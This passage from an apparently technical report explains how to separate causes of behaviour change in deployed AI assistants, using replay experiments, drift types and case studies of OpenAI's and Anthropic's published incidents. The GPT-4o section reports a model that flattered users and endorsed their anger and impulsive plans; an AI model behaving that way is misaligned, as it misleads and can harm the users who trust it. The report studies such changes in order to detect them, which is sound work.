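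Small interactions are hard to measure. In the pharmacy example, with 2,000 questions from each month and one answer per question from each system, the standard error is at most about 0.8 points for the system's share but could be as much as 1.6 points for the interaction. An estimated interaction of 1 point could therefore easily be due to chance.

Averaging over both orders may also be the wrong choice. Zhou and colleagues point out that if causes can only occur in one order, the average includes impossible orders. This could happen if the update changed what customers asked, for instance because people reworded questions that had been refused. June's questions would then never have reached March's system. In the realistic order, the system changes before the questions do. This attributes 6 points directly to the update and 6 to the change in questions, though the update may also have caused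 some of the second 6.

### Adding the system prompt

If the pharmacy also edited its system prompt between March and June, there are three factors to separate: the model, the prompt and the data. Each can be old or new, which makes eight combinations.

| Model | System prompt | March's questions | June's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 10% | 15% |
| New | Old | 13% | 19% |
| Old | New | 12% | 17% |
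| New | New | 16% | 22% |

The three factors can change in six orders. Averaging over all six assigns 4.0 points to the model, 2.5 to the prompt and 5.5 to the inputs. The model and the prompt together still account for 6.5 points, a total that can change only if all three factors interact.

A fourth factor would require 16 combinations and a fifth would require 32, so the tester should first check the logs and leave out any factor that did not change. An operator who only wants to know which change to undo needs two replays of June's questions, one with the old prompt and one with the old model. Restoring the old prompt would lower refusals from 22% to 19%, and restoring the old model would lower them to 17%.

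### When the old version is gone

Once the provider has retired March's model, nobody can run June's questions on it. The pharmacy still has that model's answers to March's questions (10%) and can run both months' questions on the current system (16% for March's and 22% for June's). It can therefore split the change only by switching the system first and then the inputs, which attributes 6 points to each.

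It may be possible to estimate the missing 15% from the stored answers. March's system refused 55% of dose questions and 5% of the others. In June, dose questions were 20% of the total, so March's system would have refused about

0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 5% = 15%

This estimate assumes that June's dose questions resembled March's and that no new kind of question had appeared. It would fail for the drug launched in May, because there would be no old answers about it. So when a provider announces that it will retire a model, the operator should run a sample of current questions through the model and save the answers while it is still available.

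If the operator stored no customer questions, comparing old and new answers to the fixed probes can still show whether the system changed, but not how much of the rise measured on live traffic that change caused. With an open-weight model, the operator can keep a copy of the weights and rebuild the old version, although different serving software may change some answers.

### Three kinds of data shift

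Operators who find that the system is unchanged often blame "the data", which can mean several things. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA. Medical AI typically predicts an outcome y, such as a diagnosis, from patient data X. The group distinguishes three types of drift according to which probability changes.

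| Type | What changes | Medical example | Example for a shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | P(X), the inputs | A model trained on one region's accents goes into use nationally | More customers ask about refunds |
| Target drift | P(y), how common each outcome is | Pneumonia becomes more common in a pandemic | A larger share of refund claims are invalid |
| Concept drift | P(y given X), the right outcome for the same input | New guidelines change the threshold for a diagnosis | The return period falls from 30 days to 14 |

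In this scheme, y is the correct outcome, and the response distribution describes the answers the system actually gives. Either can change without the other. If the return period falls from 30 days to 14 and the assistant still says 30, its behaviour has not drifted. Entropy and divergence from the earlier answers both stay at zero, but accuracy drops from 100% to zero. Testers will notice this drop only if they keep the reference answers up to date.

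Updating the reference answers can also cause a false alarm, because recorded accuracy may drop suddenly even though the system has not changed. Marking the system's old stored answers against the new reference answers shows how much of the drop comes from the change in marking. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly distinguishes changes in a model's performance from changes in how people define the outcome, but leaves a method for separating them to future work.

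The group's definition of concept drift is too broad for finding causes, because it covers both new diagnostic guidelines and a manufacturer's decision to move the threshold at which a model reports a positive result. In this report, moving the threshold counts as behavioural drift because it changes the system's settings, whereas a new guideline changes only which answers are correct.

A change outside an AI system can look like a fault within it. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a breast-screening system whose recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, tripled after a software update to the mammography equipment. The update had altered the images, but the AI model had not changed. Stored images used as probes would have given the same results as before, which would have ruled out a change to the model. But a clinic that relied on those probes alone would have missed the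 problem.

Changes in retrieval don't clearly belong to any of these types, because the passages the model reads can change while the customer's question and the correct answer stay the same. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) list retrieval index updates and configuration changes separately from shifts in users' inputs. They also recommend logging each retrieved passage's identity, rank, source and age, with a hash (a short code that changes if the text does). They intend this to catch malicious instructions hidden in documents, but the log would also show a tester which passages had changed since the last assessment.

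To measure the effect of those changes, the tester runs each probe once with the stored passages and once with newly retrieved ones. This is especially useful for a system with web search, because search results can change every day even when the company edits nothing.

Statistical tests on live data separate these causes less reliably. Dolin and colleagues note that the usual test for a change in inputs assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same, while the usual test for a change in that relation assumes that the inputs have stayed the same. In practice, both may change at once.

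The MHRA's group recommends checking first whether performance has fallen, then whether the population or the measurements have changed, and finally whether the labels have. The group offers this order as a way to decide which causes to investigate first, and considers dividing a decline among several causes an unsolved problem. In sepsis prediction, for example, a warning leads to early treatment, which changes the patients' condition, the tests that doctors order and the relation between the data and the outcome. Replay does not solve this problem, because it can divide a change only among parts that the tester can hold fixed and rerun.

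### OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025

Companies have published explanations of several changes that users noticed first. These cases are useful for testing the method because the causes are known, although outsiders have to rely on the companies' explanations.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce this sycophancy. On Monday, it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

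A tester who ran flattery probes every Wednesday would have found no difference between 23 and 30 April. Daily probes would have caught the change, but OpenAI then changed the prompt and began restoring the old model soon afterwards. Comparing Saturday 26 April with Wednesday 30 April would therefore mix the effects of the new prompt and the old model's return. An outsider could have isolated the prompt's effect only by testing in the hours between the prompt change and the start of the rollback. OpenAI could have separated the two effects properly by running both models with both prompts.

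Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users received the new version while others kept the old one. This isolates a model change well because both versions face questions from the same period. The results favoured the update because the test measured what users liked, and users liked being agreed with. The company's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, and a controlled comparison can explain changes only in the behaviour it measures.

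The cause within the model was probably also an interaction, in this case between training changes. The update combined several, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Testing this would require training versions of the model, each leaving out one change. OpenAI also found that its memory feature sometimes made the flattery worse, so probes in fresh sessions without memory might have understated the problem.

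OpenAI promised changes to both training and system prompts in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update. If OpenAI had introduced them together, a later fall in flattery would not have shown which change had caused it.

### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and hardware that ran its Claude models. The faults overlapped in time and affected different models.

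| Fault | Models affected | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 18 September |
| Servers produced highly unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from the choices | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Late August to 12 September |

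Probes to the bare model would have pointed to a cause on the provider's side, but they could not have shown whether the weights or the serving software had changed. Comparing platforms could have helped distinguish the two. Amazon and Google also offer Claude models, and neither the unlikely tokens nor the compiler bug affected those services. If a snapshot goes wrong on Anthropic's API but keeps working elsewhere, a fault in the serving software is much more likely than a change in the weights.

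The routing fault would have been the hardest to find. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests in early August and, after a routine change in how the company spread requests over its servers, 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. If a misrouted request was 20 percentage points more likely to fail a probe, the overall failure rate would have risen by only 0.16 points in early August and 3.2 points in the worst hour. Routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Twenty repeats in one session could all have been routed correctly or all misrouted, so a tester would have needed many separate sessions to estimate the share of requests affected.

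The other two faults needed simpler checks. A program that counts unexpected characters would have found the Thai text, and Anthropic has since added such a test. The compiler bug should show up most clearly on probes with one near-certain answer, because a new answer would suddenly replace the usual one. The bug depended on batch size, so the tester would have needed to repeat those probes at busy and quiet times.

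Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline. The company blames noise in the evaluations and the model's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. By the time it published its account, it had developed evaluations that more reliably distinguished working systems from broken ones. It also planned to run evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use.

### Anthropic's product changes of March and April 2026

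The faults described in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* came from the application. They affected Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and two related products. Anthropic says the API was not affected, so results from tests sent directly through the API should have stayed steady while results from tests run through Claude Code changed.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Check that would single it out |
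|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Repeat the probes with effort set to high |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Resume a session after more than an hour |
| A system prompt instruction limited the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Run the prompt with and without the instruction |

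Each probe normally needs a fresh session, but fresh sessions alone would never have triggered the deletion bug. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. Instead, the software cleared it at every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. A probe for this bug would start a task, leave it for more than an hour, continue for several turns and then ask the model to explain an earlier decision.

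The dates also help to separate the causes. The lower effort setting was the only one of the three active until 26 March, and the deletion bug was the only one active between 7 and 10 April. None was active from 11 to 15 April, so a tester who compared 1 March with 12 April would have concluded that nothing had happened.

The length instruction arrived on 16 April, the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so anyone who switched that day got a new model and a new prompt together. For users who stayed with Opus 4.6, only the prompt and application changed, so comparing that model's responses before and after that day would have isolated the effect of those changes.

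Anthropic's internal tests had shown no decline from the instruction over several weeks. After complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic then withdrew the instruction. It also reported that the instruction lowered performance in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it in an older version of the prompt might have given a different result.

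### When the users have changed

In both of Anthropic's cases, the company at first found it hard to tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Complaints can also increase because people expect more. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied this on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, a tie or "both are bad".

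The analysis covered 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of fixed models (dated snapshots or models with published weights). Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes both early and late in the period, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Among 2024 votes that chose one of the two answers, the stronger model's share did not change.

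A simple model of how this can happen is that a voter rejects both answers when the better one falls below a threshold r. A higher r then produces more rejections even if the answers are the same. But harder questions would have a similar effect, because they can make both answers worse without changing which is better. So the steady ranking does not show that the voters changed, and that conclusion depends on the checks for other causes.

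| Comparison | Monthly rise in "both are bad" votes (points) |
|---|---|
| All pairs of fixed models | 1.71 |
| Allowing for the language, topic and difficulty of questions | 1.63 |
| Easy, single-question conversations in English | 1.30 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter and same pair of models | 2.30 |

The rise persists in every comparison, so rising standards are the most likely explanation for much of it. New visitors also became stricter, since people who arrived later were harsher on the same pair in their first recorded vote. However, the data contain only labels describing the questions and answers, so a subtler change in the questions could have contributed. "Same voter" means the same internet address, which several people may share. The figure of 2.30 comes from fewer than 12,000 votes.

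If ratings fall while the answers to fixed probes stay the same, that is a sign that graders' standards are rising. Human graders need a control just as an automatic judge does. Suppose graders accepted 80% of answers in January and 72% in June. If they regrade January's stored answers in June, without seeing the dates, and accept only 74% of them, then stricter grading accounts for 6 of the 8 points. Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction on Chatbot Arena. For each model, they estimated the monthly shift from pairs that did not include that model and subtracted it from the model's results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

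However, rising standards are a poor reason to dismiss complaints. The users who complained about GPT-4o in 2025 and Claude in 2025 and 2026 were right. On Chatbot Arena, standards rose gradually for nearly all the models, whereas a fault usually starts on a particular date and affects only some models or products. A sudden rise in complaints about one product is therefore a good reason to run the probes again that day.
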